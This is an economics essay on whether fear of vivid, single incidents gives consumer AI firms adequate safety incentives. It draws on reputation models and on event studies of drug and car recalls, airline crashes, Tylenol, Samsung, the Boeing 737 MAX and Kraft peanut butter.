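# Do Vivid Single-Incident Failures Give Consumer AI Firms Adequate Safety Incentives?

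## When would fear of a bad incident make a firm careful enough?

Consumer AI products can injure people. A chatbot can encourage a distressed user to do something dangerous, and a robotaxi can hit a pedestrian. Firms have selfish reasons to prevent such injuries, because customers may leave, courts may award damages to victims, and regulators may fine a company or revoke its permit.

Some economists and industry figures think the fear of losing customers provides most of a firm's incentive to be careful. They argue that people use an AI product only if they trust it, and that trust brings them back, so the firm's future profit depends on it. One notorious failure can destroy both, which gives the firm a strong reason to spend money on safety even where no law requires it. They have in mind a vivid incident, which is a single, datable failure with an identifiable victim or a striking image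 that draws wide public attention.

Governments can leave a good deal of AI safety to firms' self-interest if fear of a bad incident makes firms careful enough. But a firm can fear scandal and still take too little care, or take care over the wrong things. Its incentive is adequate only if the loss it expects is about as large as the total expected harm to everyone, because only then will it take the care that society would want.

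### Trust as something a firm can lose

The classic version of the argument is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Their model deliberately leaves out courts that enforce promises and managers who value honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot judge a product's quality, beyond some minimum, until they have bought it. But they talk to each other, so a firm that cheats one customer becomes a "notorious" cheater. By the next round of purchases every buyer knows, nobody forgets, and nobody buys from that firm again unless they can check the goods beforehand.

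The threat of losing customers is not enough to keep a firm honest. In a textbook competitive market, the price just covers the cost of production, so an honest firm earns no extra profit, loses nothing when its customers leave, and will always cheat. Honesty is profitable only if buyers pay more than the product costs to make, year after year, so that the firm has future profits to lose.

The extra price that customers must pay to keep a firm honest depends on the interest rate. Klein and Leffler compared the profit an honest firm earns every year, forever, with the profit a firm can make from a single year of cheating. If the interest rate is r, cheating is less profitable as long as it yields less than (1 + r)/r times the honest firm's yearly profit. At 5%, that multiple is 21, so a firm that earns $10 million a year from its customers' trust will keep its promises unless it can make more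 than $210 million in one year by breaking them. Klein and Leffler called the extra price "protection money" and likened a firm's spending on its brand to collateral.

They also note in passing that a growing firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest, since more of its profit lies in the future. By this reasoning, a young AI company with a fast-growing user base should be unusually afraid of scandal. But they add that if everyone knows the date on which a firm will close, no premium can keep it honest, because in its last period it has no future sales to protect. An AI start-up that is about to run out of money is close to that position.

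Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result and tied the premium to the time buyers take to catch on. The working-paper version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), has a compact formula for the price that keeps a firm from skimping:

price = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

Here c(q) is the cost of making a product of quality q, c(q₀) is the cost of the worst product a firm may legally sell, and r is the interest rate over one production period. The bracketed term is what a firm saves by skimping. If a careful version costs $100 to make, a careless one costs $60, and r is 5%, a premium of $2 is enough.

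That assumes buyers always notice by the next period. Shapiro pointed out that some qualities, such as safety features, stay hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers have only a one-in-ten chance of noticing in each period, r in the formula is divided by one-tenth, and the premium has to be $20. This makes reputation an expensive way to guarantee safety. Shapiro had already shown in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) that reputations work imperfectly in general, because they reward good quality only after a lag.

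### How much weight the evidence on product scares can bear

The legal scholars Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, put the most weight on market pressure. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay customers whom their defective products hurt. Polinsky and Shavell doubted that it is worth its cost for many widely sold products, because the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive. They also argued that firms would make such products fairly safe without it, because regulators watch them and customers avoid dangerous products.

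Some brands have lost most of their sales after a safety scare. In 1982, seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, and its market share fell from 35% to 5%. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports in the mid-1980s that its cars accelerated on their own.

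Polinsky and Shavell expected this pressure to be strongest for products that sell in large numbers. Reporters and regulators look for problems in products that tens of thousands of people use. A big company also has more sales to lose, often sells other products under the same name, and tends to plan for the long run. By contrast, faults in a local manufacturer's space heaters might get a brief mention in the press at most. A leading chatbot or a robotaxi fleet is closer to a widely used product like Tylenol than to those space heaters.

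The examples show that a scare can drive away most of a firm's customers for a while. But Polinsky and Shavell listed only scares that did so and did not count the incidents after which sales held up, so their list can't be used to estimate a typical loss. The figures also give little indication of how long customers stayed away.

Polinsky and Shavell's statistical evidence is indirect. For instance, small-aircraft makers' spending on liability claims and legal defence grew about ninefold between the 1970s and the 1980s, but researchers found no fall in fatal accidents that they could link to it. Polinsky and Shavell took results like this as support for their view that market forces and regulation had already made manufacturers careful. But the result would be the same if lawsuits were simply a poor way to make aircraft safer. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) also disputed their wider conclusion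 about the law in a response in the same journal. The reputational argument depends only on the narrower claim that sales fall when customers learn of a danger, which seems sound enough.

It is less clear whether customers will pay for safety before anything has gone wrong. Polinsky and Shavell cited Volvo, which can charge more for its cars, apparently because buyers think them safe. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) compared Volvo's success with an earlier failure by Ford, which offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and advertised them heavily but gained no competitive edge. Three years later Volvo introduced the three-point belt, and it went on to become one of the best-known car brands. Safety can therefore help sell a product, but a firm cannot count on it. Arbel thinks AI developers will need extra rewards before they compete on safety.

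### The argument applied to AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They started from the standard view in law and economics that if buyers prefer safer products and know which ones are safe, they will refuse to buy unsafe ones or will pay less for them. A company that releases an unsafe product also damages its reputation and invites lawsuits and burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should therefore see for itself that careful development is worthwhile.

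Askell and her co-authors treated companies as though they cared only about profit, an assumption they did not find plausible, in order to study a kind of worst case. Founders and employees who care about the public will usually push a company towards more caution, so if profit alone were enough to make companies careful, there would be little to worry about. Askell and her co-authors did not think it was enough, and judged that AI companies have the same incentives as companies in other industries, only weaker.

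Investors seem to believe that safety helps profits, at least when surveyed. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper in favour of independent certification, cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, partly because they avoid costly incidents and partly because they earn customers' trust. But only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Investors who want to reward careful firms but cannot identify them give firms little reason to be careful.

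AI firms themselves warn investors about reputation. When Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the risks it listed ranged from human extinction to the reputation of its chief executive, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the filing of Meta, the owner of Facebook, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, but it does suggest that companies, as well as academics, see reputation as something a firm can lose.

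Few serious writers claim that market forces alone can protect society. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes one of the fuller recent cases for using insurance, audits, procurement rules and investors' checks to steer AI companies, but it explicitly does not make that claim. The interesting disagreement is over how much market forces can do, and for which harms.

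### What an incident costs, and who pays

After an incident, a firm faces direct costs and reputational loss. Direct costs are fines, court damages, recalls and repairs. Reputational loss is the profit the firm forgoes because customers, partners or investors trust it less. If a robotaxi injures someone, the settlement with the victim is a direct cost. Reputational loss includes the profit the firm loses when nervous passengers stop booking rides or a car maker backs out of a joint project.

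Neither part is necessarily connected to the damage done. Much of the harm may fall on people who are neither the firm's customers nor its investors. Polinsky and Shavell illustrated this with a pizza parlour, which will lose business if its pizzas give people food poisoning but probably will not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians, because the pizza is as good as before. Robotaxis can injure both passengers and strangers outside the car.

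Economists usually estimate these losses with an event study, which measures how far a share price departs from its predicted path around a piece of news. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) gives the standard account. A share price reflects investors' forecast of all the firm's future profits, so a sudden change in the price can be read as their forecast of everything the incident will cost the firm.

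The researcher has to find the day on which investors first learned of the event, which may come well after the accident itself. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise great care over this date and a window around it that is as short as possible, since other news creeps into a long one. The researcher then takes a stretch of ordinary trading before the event and works out how the share normally moves with the market as a whole. The part of a day's return that the market's movement does not explain is the abnormal return:

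abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The numbers a and b come from the ordinary days. Adding up the abnormal returns over the window gives the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose a firm's shares are worth $10 billion. Over the 120 trading days before the news, they moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and the intercept a was zero. On the day the public hears of a fatal accident, the market falls 0.5%, so the shares should fall 0.6%. They fall 4.6%, an abnormal return of −4%. The next day the market rises 1%, so the shares should rise 1.2%, but they rise only 0.2%, an abnormal return of −1%. The cumulative abnormal return is −5%, or about $500 million. If analysts expect fines, damages and repairs to cost $150 million, the remaining $350 million is the estimated reputational loss.

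Because that last step is subtraction, the remainder includes everything the researcher has not otherwise accounted for, such as fear of new regulation or panic that passes within a month. The method also needs a share price, so it cannot directly measure the effect on a company that has not sold shares to the public. If the AI business is a small part of a very large company, even the ruin of that business may be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily changes in the share price.

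A deeper limitation is that an event study can include only incidents that became news. It estimates what a firm loses once people know about a failure and blame the firm for it, but not how often that happens, which matters just as much.

### When the firm's loss is the right size

Suppose a firm spends x on care, and the chance of a failure is p(x), which falls as x rises. If the failure happens, it does harm H to everyone put together. With probability d the failure becomes known and people blame the firm, which then suffers a reputational loss R and direct costs F. The loss that the firm expects from a failure is therefore

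L = d × (R + F)

A firm that cares only about money will choose x to minimize x + p(x)L, while the best choice for society minimizes x + p(x)H. The firm will spend on care until one more dollar saves it just one dollar of expected loss, whereas society would want it to spend until one more dollar saves just one dollar of expected harm. The firm's incentive is adequate when L equals H, because the two stopping points are then the same.

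Markets don't automatically make L equal to H. H is injuries and damage. R is the firm's lost profit, much of which may go to rivals when customers switch, so R can be much larger or much smaller than H. F depends on what courts and regulators do, and d depends on whether anyone filmed the incident.

Suppose, for example, that p(x) = 0.1 × exp(−x/2), with all money in millions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing has a 10% chance of failure, and each further million cuts the remaining chance by about two-fifths. If L is above 20, the firm's best choice leaves a failure probability of 2/L. Below that, even the first dollar of care does not pay for itself, so the firm spends nothing.

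Suppose the harm H is $100 million, so the right failure probability is 2/100, or 2%. Suppose also that a firm that gets caught loses $300 million, three times the harm it did. If people find out and blame the firm half the time, L is $150 million and the firm reduces the probability to 1.3%, which is more care than the harm justifies. If they do so one time in ten, L is $30 million and the firm reduces it only to 6.7%, which is too little care. The firm takes the right amount of care only if the chance of blame is one in three.

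| Firm's expected loss from a failure, L ($m) | Spending on care ($m) | Chance of failure | Care plus expected harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 10.0 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 6.7% | 7.5 |
| 100 (equal to the harm) | 3.2 | 2% | 5.2 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.3% | 5.4 |
| 270 | 5.2 | 0.7% | 5.9 |

The last column shows the total cost to society, which in this example rises more when L is too small than when it is too large. An L of 150, one and a half times the harm of 100, wastes less than $0.2 million, while an L of 30 wastes more than $2 million. That is partly because 30 is proportionally further from 100 than 150 is. But an L of 333, which is too large by the same proportion as 30 is too small, would waste about $1 million, still less than half as much as an L of 30. On these numbers, anyone unsure whether firms fear scandal too much or too little should worry more about too little.

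### What vividness changes

A vivid incident is one that people hear about and remember. Vividness raises d, because a failure with a video and a named victim is hard to miss or deny. It also raises R, because it frightens more customers into leaving. It doesn't change H, because publicity doesn't make an injury worse for the victim.

So a firm can spend too much on preventing one failure and too little on preventing another. A company might face two possible failures, each of which would do $100 million of harm and each of which it can prevent on the terms in the table. One is a street collision that bystanders would certainly film, where d is 0.9 and R + F is 300, so L is 270. The other is bad advice that slightly worsens the health of a great many users. Few of them would trace the problem to its source, and those who did would make a dull news story. If d is 0.1 and R + F is 100, L is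 10. The company would then spend $5.2 million on preventing the collision and nothing on preventing the bad advice.

The cost of care plus expected harm comes to $15.9 million, when it could have been $10.4 million, even though the firm faces an average loss of $140 million per failure, well above the harm. An outsider who looked only at that average would call the firm overcautious. L has to equal H for each kind of failure separately, because getting the average right doesn't help if the care goes to the wrong kinds of failure.

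The Audi scare is a real case of loss without matching harm. The company's American sales fell from about 74,000 cars in 1985 to fewer than 23,000 three years later. A government study then blamed the drivers. If the cars had no mechanical fault, better engineering of the suspected parts could not have prevented the panic. The condition therefore assumes that care reduces the chance of the loss. Even a very large penalty may give firms no reason to improve if it falls equally on careful and careless ones.

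Polinsky and Shavell also described the opposite error, in which customers respond weakly when losses are small or infrequent, hard to trace to a product, delayed by many years, or concealed. Much of what people fear from AI fits that description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about diffuse harms, which are spread thinly over many people or a long time with no single event to report, and adds that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. For such harms, d and R may both be close to zero.

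### Where AI firms may fall short of the condition

Askell and her co-authors list reasons why the usual incentives might fail in AI, and most of them correspond to a term in the condition. One reason concerns d and its timing. Buyers cannot inspect a complex machine-learning model any more than airline passengers can inspect the flight software. They can wait to see which products fail, but by then the harm has already happened, and some harms are irreversible.

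The companies may not know their own risks either. Engineers still struggle to explain why a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, produces a given output, and they cannot test every possible input. A firm might face the right L and still spend too little because it underestimates p(x).

Harm to third parties is a problem with R. Askell and her colleagues gave the example of software that helps courts decide whom to hold before trial. Its biases hurt the accused, but the customer is the court. They also mentioned lost trust in online information, for which it may be hard to hold any one company responsible, and harm to future generations, who cannot punish anybody.

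People may also blame the wrong firm, or all of them. Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers know which firm made what. When buyers don't know, a bad product reduces sales across the industry, and its maker bears only a share of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this to the most advanced AI, arguing that firms that take fewer precautions can free-ride on the good reputation of more careful competitors. It acknowledges that no rare and severe accident of the relevant kind had yet happened, so there was no direct evidence on how a shared reputation affects firms' efforts to prevent one.

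L is also capped, because no firm can lose more than it is worth. Askell and her co-authors observed in a footnote that companies might therefore give too little weight to catastrophes.

Their main concern, though, was speed, which L does not include. Testing takes time, so if the first company to release a new kind of system wins much of the market, a firm that spends a dollar on care also loses some of its lead. Suppose that lost lead is worth another dollar. In the worked example, the firm then settles on a failure probability of 4/L instead of 2/L. Even if its expected loss equals the harm, that probability is 4%, double the right level. The lost lead is mostly a rival's gain, so it gives society no reason to accept the extra risk. The rival faces the same temptation, and each firm that cuts its testing gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

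Askell and her colleagues called this a pessimistic scenario. Being first is not always an advantage, and late entrants often do better because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. They also asked why drug companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, industry rules, liability and market forces together make drug companies bear more of the consequences of their own failures than AI companies do.

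## How much do shareholders lose after recalls and fatal accidents?

Economists have tried since the 1980s to measure how much scandals cost companies with listed shares. They have mostly studied product recalls and plane crashes, which happen often enough to average over and are fairly easy to date. Their estimates range from no detectable loss to nearly a fifth of a company's value within two weeks.

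### Drug recalls

Most later work starts from Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), which covered both drugs and cars. In a version for a Federal Trade Commission conference, Jarrell and Peltzman examined 32 drug recalls between 1974 and 1982, including most of the largest and most hazardous. They estimated each recall's direct cost, usually by assuming that every recalled unit became worthless. This cost averaged 0.5% of the company's market value, but the average abnormal return over the ten trading days around the news was −6.1%, a loss about twelve times as large. Shares fell in nine cases out of ten and showed no systematic recovery over the next fifty trading days.

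Shareholders lost more on average when a recall was publicized, but this is only weak evidence that vivid failures cost more. The average loss was 3.8% when the *Wall Street Journal* did not cover the recall and the product stayed on sale, and 6.4% when the *Journal* covered it. It was 12.2% for the five recalls in which the company withdrew the product indefinitely, all of which the *Journal* covered. The *Journal* also tended to cover the more expensive recalls. Once Jarrell and Peltzman allowed for direct costs, withdrawals and the movement of other drug shares, coverage added only 1.6 percentage points, and the margin of error easily included zero.

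They never fully explained why shareholders lost so much. Their best guess was that investors expected customers to lose faith in the company's other products too. Gerard Butters, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who commented on the paper, could not account for the full loss with lost sales or lawsuits either. He suspected that investors overreact. If prices then recover slowly, over months or years, researchers would have trouble detecting the recovery and traders would have trouble profiting from it.

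### The dispute over car recalls

Car recalls are harder to study because investors expect them. Suppose a recall would cost a company K, and investors already think there is a probability p that one will happen in the next fortnight. The share price is then already lower by pK, and the announcement removes only the rest:

price change on announcement = −(1 − p) × K

The carmakers Jarrell and Peltzman studied each had two or three major recalls a year, so p was about 0.1. The average measured loss of 1.6% therefore implies a true cost of about 1.8%. The measured loss was about $140 million per recall at 1981 prices, or roughly $200 per car. In 1982, General Motors was spending about $35 per recalled car.

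Other researchers have had trouble finding the same loss.

| Study | Recalls | Trading days around the news | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 116 major recalls, 1967–81 | 5 before to 5 after | −1.6% |
| Jarrell and Peltzman, later years only | 63 major recalls, 1975–81 | 5 before to 5 after | −2.5% |
| Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly | 29 recalls, 1975–81 | 5 before to 5 after | −0.3%, not distinguishable from zero |
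| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 major recalls without advance warning, in four two-year periods from 1967 to 1983 | day before and day of the report | −0.6% |
| Stephan | 201 recalls of over 250,000 vehicles, 1980–2016 | 5 before to 5 after | +0.3%, not distinguishable from zero |

Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) directly challenged these findings in a reply also called *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They reexamined the recalls of 1975 to 1981, where the losses had looked largest, reclassified some of the data and dropped recalls that overlapped with others. Most of the loss disappeared, and only one of the 29 remaining recalls had a statistically significant effect.

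But twenty-nine recalls are too few to estimate the average return precisely. If their returns varied as much as those of the original 63, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a 2% loss to a 1.4% gain. That range rules out the 2.5% loss that Jarrell and Peltzman reported for those years, but not the 1.6% loss they reported for the whole period.

Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, found that shares fell when the news came out but rose by 1.1% on the sixth and seventh trading days afterwards, more than making up for the fall. Jarrell and Peltzman had measured returns only up to the fifth day. Bromiley and Marcus thought investors might have overreacted and then corrected themselves, but acknowledged that the rebound could be an anomaly.

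A car executive who watched the company's share price after each recall would have learned almost nothing from it. In about 40% of cases the shares did better than usual when the recall became public, and on 64% of those days the newspaper carried other stories about the same company. The losses were clear only in 1977 and 1978, when the American road-safety agency was enforcing the rules vigorously, Ford was facing a scandal over fires in its Pinto cars, and Chrysler was at growing risk of bankruptcy.

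A longer record partly supports Jarrell and Peltzman. Barber and Darrough (1996), in *Product Reliability and Firm Value*, followed three American and three Japanese carmakers from 1973 to 1992. According to UC Davis' summary, *Study Says Japanese Cars Have More Reliability Than U.S. Cars*, shareholders on average suffered notable losses from recalls. The American companies recalled 44 to 50% of the cars they sold and the Japanese ones 21 to 37%, a gap that two decades of recalls and shareholder losses had not closed.

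Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, found no average effect in a much larger and more recent sample. This undergraduate thesis takes its dates from the safety agency's records, which may lag behind the first press reports. Stephan also mentions another possible reason for the result, which is consistent with the formula above. If recalls have become so routine that investors expect them, p is close to 1, and an announcement will hardly move the price even when K is large.

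Shareholders generally do lose money when other products are recalled. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, a study of 1,460 American recalls from 1990 to 2014, reports significant losses on announcement that vary by industry. Outside the car industry, *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth* (Davidson and Worrell, 1992) found larger losses when companies had to replace the product or refund its price. However, the consultancy NERA could find no effect on Mattel's share price from its several recalls of Chinese-made toys in 2007, despite heavy press coverage.

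Recent research has moved on to other questions without resolving the disagreement over carmakers' own losses. In *Contagion in the Supply Chain*, for instance, Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues (2025) study the shareholders of carmakers' suppliers. They argue that these shareholders have more to worry about the more their company depends on the carmaker in trouble. A routine car recall probably costs the carmaker's shareholders 1 or 2% at most, and quite possibly nothing measurable.

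### Tylenol

Johnson & Johnson lost far more in 1982, when seven people died around Chicago after someone put cyanide into its Tylenol capsules. According to Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982), the company's shares fell by $7 within a few days, from about $46 the night before the crisis. Jarrell and Peltzman put the abnormal return over ten trading days at −15.9%, a loss Butters valued at more than $1 billion. The recall, new packaging and extra advertising were to cost about $100 million.

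The share price soon recovered part of its fall, and Fortune reported later that autumn that it had steadied in the low 40s. But the American stock market rose by about 10% in October 1982, so the price was still well below where it would otherwise have been.

The brand itself recovered better. In the teaching notes *Brand Names*, Maloney (1999) credits a vigorous advertising campaign with making Tylenol the market leader again, and says that a year of it cost about as much as the shareholders had lost. But Johnson & Johnson is unlikely to have spent $1 billion in a year advertising products with annual sales of only about $450 million.

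Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, also found losses far above the direct costs, and took them as support for Klein and Leffler's theory that a valuable brand works like collateral. Of the later painkiller poisonings Mitchell studied, only another Tylenol poisoning, in 1986, led to significant losses. The other brands were much less prominent, so their makers had less brand value to lose.

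Johnson & Johnson's loss of $1 billion for seven deaths comes to more than $140 million per death, while American regulators today value preventing a death at roughly $13 million. The company's loss was clearly larger than the harm. Johnson & Johnson hadn't poisoned anybody, although tamper-resistant packaging might have prevented the deaths.

### Airline crashes and the question of fault

After plane crashes, the imbalance usually runs the other way. Airlines insure against most of the direct costs, so a fall in their shares should mainly reflect lost bookings and higher future insurance premiums. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares lost an average of 1.3% on the first trading day.

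Airlines lost an average of $4.5 million in share value after a crash, according to Moses and Savage's *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*. Even if a crash killed only ten people, that would be $450,000 per death. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference from the Tylenol case. Borenstein and Zimmerman judged the losses statistically significant but quite small compared with the total cost of an accident to society. They found little or no fall in demand after crashes before deregulation in 1978, and only weak evidence of a fall after crashes since then.

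An average over all crashes might hide a sharper reaction to those the airline could have prevented. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit*, separated 34 crashes that involved pilot error from 22 in which the airline was not at fault. Shares fell by about 1.6% on the first day and 2.3% over two days after the pilot-error crashes, with little or no reaction after the others. Insurers raised their rates only for airlines at fault, and the Cato Institute's *The Flight from Equity* (1988), which describes an early draft of the study, attributes about a third of the loss to those higher rates. Mitchell and Maloney attribute the rest to lost business and goodwill.

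A useful incentive requires investors to punish carelessness and forgive bad luck, but the estimates do not establish that they do. Share prices fell about half as much after crashes that were not the airline's fault as after those that were, but the estimate for the no-fault crashes is very imprecise, and the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. Investors also reacted within two days, while investigators usually take months to work out who was to blame. Scheraga and Ornstein concluded in *Market forces and airline safety* that the price movements reflect traders' use of airline shares as short-term investments and give airlines no direct reason to improve safety.

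Aircraft makers can lose money too. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) estimated that they lost an average of $21.3 million when a fatal crash raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and argued that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss. One accident may account for much of that average. In May 1979 a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its value in four days, and about another 10% when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the FAA let the model keep flying and the company's shares moved roughly in line with the market.

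### Samsung's burning phones and Boeing's 737 MAX

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 smartphone in August 2016, and some of the batteries caught fire. It recalled 2.5 million phones in early September, but some of the replacements also caught fire. On 11 October, Samsung discontinued the phone and its shares fell by 8%, cutting the company's market value by about $17 billion.

Samsung told investors that the affair would cost it about $5.4 billion in operating profit by the following spring, including lost sales. The one-day fall in its market value was about three times that estimate. When the American recall began, the product-safety regulator had 92 reports of overheating, including 26 of burns. As with Tylenol, the loss seems far larger than the harm that had occurred by then. The shares reached a record high before the end of the year, but this doesn't prove that investors had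 overreacted in October, because memory chips, Samsung's most profitable product, were booming.

Boeing's 737 MAX did much more damage. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people, after flight-control software relying on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing's shares fell 6.6% that day, when investors were also worried about tariffs on trade with China. Boeing kept building the plane and airlines kept flying it. By 1 March 2019, the shares had reached a record of about $440, more than a fifth above their price before the crash.

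Early attention had focused on Lion Air's maintenance and pilots, and the investigation was still under way. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and Boeing began working on a software fix. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes fly in the meantime. Investors could not react to the estimate because the public learned of it only a year later, from a congressional committee. Airlines that had ordered the plane could not easily switch, because Airbus, the only other large supplier, had a waiting list of several years.

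On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and making it hard to blame a single airline. China grounded the plane the next day, European regulators followed, and the FAA did the same on 13 March, citing evidence that the two flights were similar. Boeing's shares lost 11% of their value, about $27 billion, in two trading days, while the market rose by nearly 2%. The MAX did not return to service in the United States until late 2020, and Boeing stopped making it for several months that year. In January 2020 the company put the cost at more than $18 billion, mostly compensation to airlines and extra production costs.

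In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in mid-air. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded about 170 planes, and Boeing's shares fell 8% on the next trading day, more than on the day of the Lion Air crash. Much as they had with the DC-10, investors seem to have reacted more to the chance that regulators would stop Boeing from delivering planes than to the number of deaths.

### What a fall in the share price measures

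The reputational part of Boeing's $27 billion fall in market value depends on the costs investors expected in March 2019, when nobody knew how long the grounding would last. If they expected $5 billion, the reputational loss was $22 billion, and if they expected $20 billion, it was $7 billion. Subtracting Boeing's actual costs of $18 billion gives $9 billion, but this is only right if investors expected that amount. Researchers can rarely observe what investors expected at the time.

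Investors' expectations can also be badly wrong. In 1974 the drug company A. H. Robins withdrew the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that doctors had connected with the deaths of some users, and its shares lost about $150 million in value. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated the costs of the withdrawal and the lawsuits, including projected claims up to 1987, at less than a third of that. They tentatively suggested that shareholders had lost more than the harm was worth. In August 1985, two months after their paper came out, Robins filed for bankruptcy because of the claims, which a court later put at nearly $2.5 billion. That is about $700 million when discounted to 1974 at the 10% a year Jarrell and Peltzman had used, so the fall in Robins's share value had been much too small.

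Butters warned against reading large losses as proof of adequate incentives. Some of a firm's losses, such as damages paid to victims, correspond to real injuries, so if a recall costs the firm more than expected, the defect may also have done more harm than expected. He also noted that all these losses occurred under existing safety regulation. Without a regulator to order recalls or ground planes, investors might react quite differently.

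A costly recall also doesn't deter a firm that doesn't expect one. Bromiley and Marcus estimated the payoffs for a company selling 1.5 million cars like the Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. The company would gain between $5 million and $21 million by leaving the fault in and launching early, even after paying for lawsuits, but a recall would cost it between $34 million and $151 million. On these figures, a company that cared only about money would fix the tank if it put the chance of a recall above a threshold somewhere between 4% and 62%.

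Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, argues that even very large losses may be too small to make firms put enough effort into quality. In the model, customers can't see that effort, and a recall is a public sign that it was too low. When the model is fitted to data on transport equipment makers from 1978 to 2007, reputation accounts for 8.3% of a firm's value. Firms still make far too little effort when they lose up to twelve times the direct cost of a recall, so Jovanovic proposes a tax on recalls paired with a subsidy for production. The result depends heavily on the model, and the twelvefold figure comes from Jarrell and Peltzman's data on drug recalls. Their figures for cars, $200 in losses against $35 in direct costs, suggest a multiple nearer six, which would presumably make the incentive weaker still.

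Small losses are also hard to interpret. An airline's shares may barely move after a crash because travellers don't care much about safety or can't tell which airlines are safe. Another possible reason is that travellers already knew even careful airlines have occasional accidents, so the crash didn't change their opinion of the airline. In that case, the airline could be staying careful because it would lose much more if it became careless. An event study can't distinguish between these explanations, because the share price hardly moves in either case.

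## Do customers come back, and do rivals suffer too?

A share price reflects what investors expect customers to do after an incident, but marketing researchers can study what customers actually did. Supermarkets keep weekly sales records, and some households let research firms record all their shopping. With a few years of these records, researchers can predict what a brand would have sold without a scare and compare that with its actual sales. They can also see how long each household waited before buying the brand again, and whether advertising shortened the wait.

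### Peanut butter in Australia

Researchers have studied one recall especially closely. In June 1996, Australian health officials linked peanut butter made by Kraft to a salmonella outbreak with more than 100 reported cases. Contaminated peanuts from an outside supplier had got into Eta, the smaller of Kraft's two brands. Kraft withdrew Eta and, as a precaution, its Kraft-brand peanut butter, which used different raw materials. Both brands stayed off the shelves for 21 weeks.

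Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe (2007), in *The Impact of a Product-Harm Crisis on Marketing Effectiveness*, followed weekly sales at a leading supermarket chain in New South Wales from April 1995 to the end of 1999. In the first four weeks after Kraft and Eta returned to sale, Kraft sold 29% less than just before the recall and Eta sold 59% less. Within about a year, both brands were earning roughly what the researchers' model predicted they would have earned without the recall.

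| Period | Kraft revenue against prediction | Eta revenue against prediction |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 1996 (mostly off sale) | −84% | −90% |
| January to June 1997 | −6% | −7% |
| July to December 1997 | −2% | +2% |

The two brands lost A$1.86 million in revenue at this one chain, more than 90% of it in the second half of 1996. They were off sale for 21 of those 26 weeks, so they would have lost about 80% of their revenue for that period even if every customer had wanted to keep buying them. Most of the loss therefore came from the recall itself, and only a small part came from customers who could have bought the peanut butter and chose not to.

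But winning those customers back was expensive. Before the recall, a lasting 10% increase in advertising eventually raised Kraft's sales by about 3.4% and Eta's by 3.2%. Afterwards, the same increase raised Kraft's by 2.4% and Eta's by 0.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kraft's customers also became more sensitive to price. The Kraft brand's weekly advertising over the next three years averaged 70% more than before the recall, so its sales figures alone understate the cost of the recovery.

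Household records suggest a slower return. In *Weathering product-harm crises*, Cleeren, Dekimpe and Helsen studied 615 households in Sydney and Melbourne that had bought peanut butter before the recall, and estimated when they would buy each brand again. By the end of 2000, 49% of the households had bought Kraft again and 20% had bought Eta again. These percentages understate customers' willingness to return, because many of the households had not been buying the two brands before the recall. Among those that did buy again, the median wait was 196 days for Kraft and 341 for Eta.

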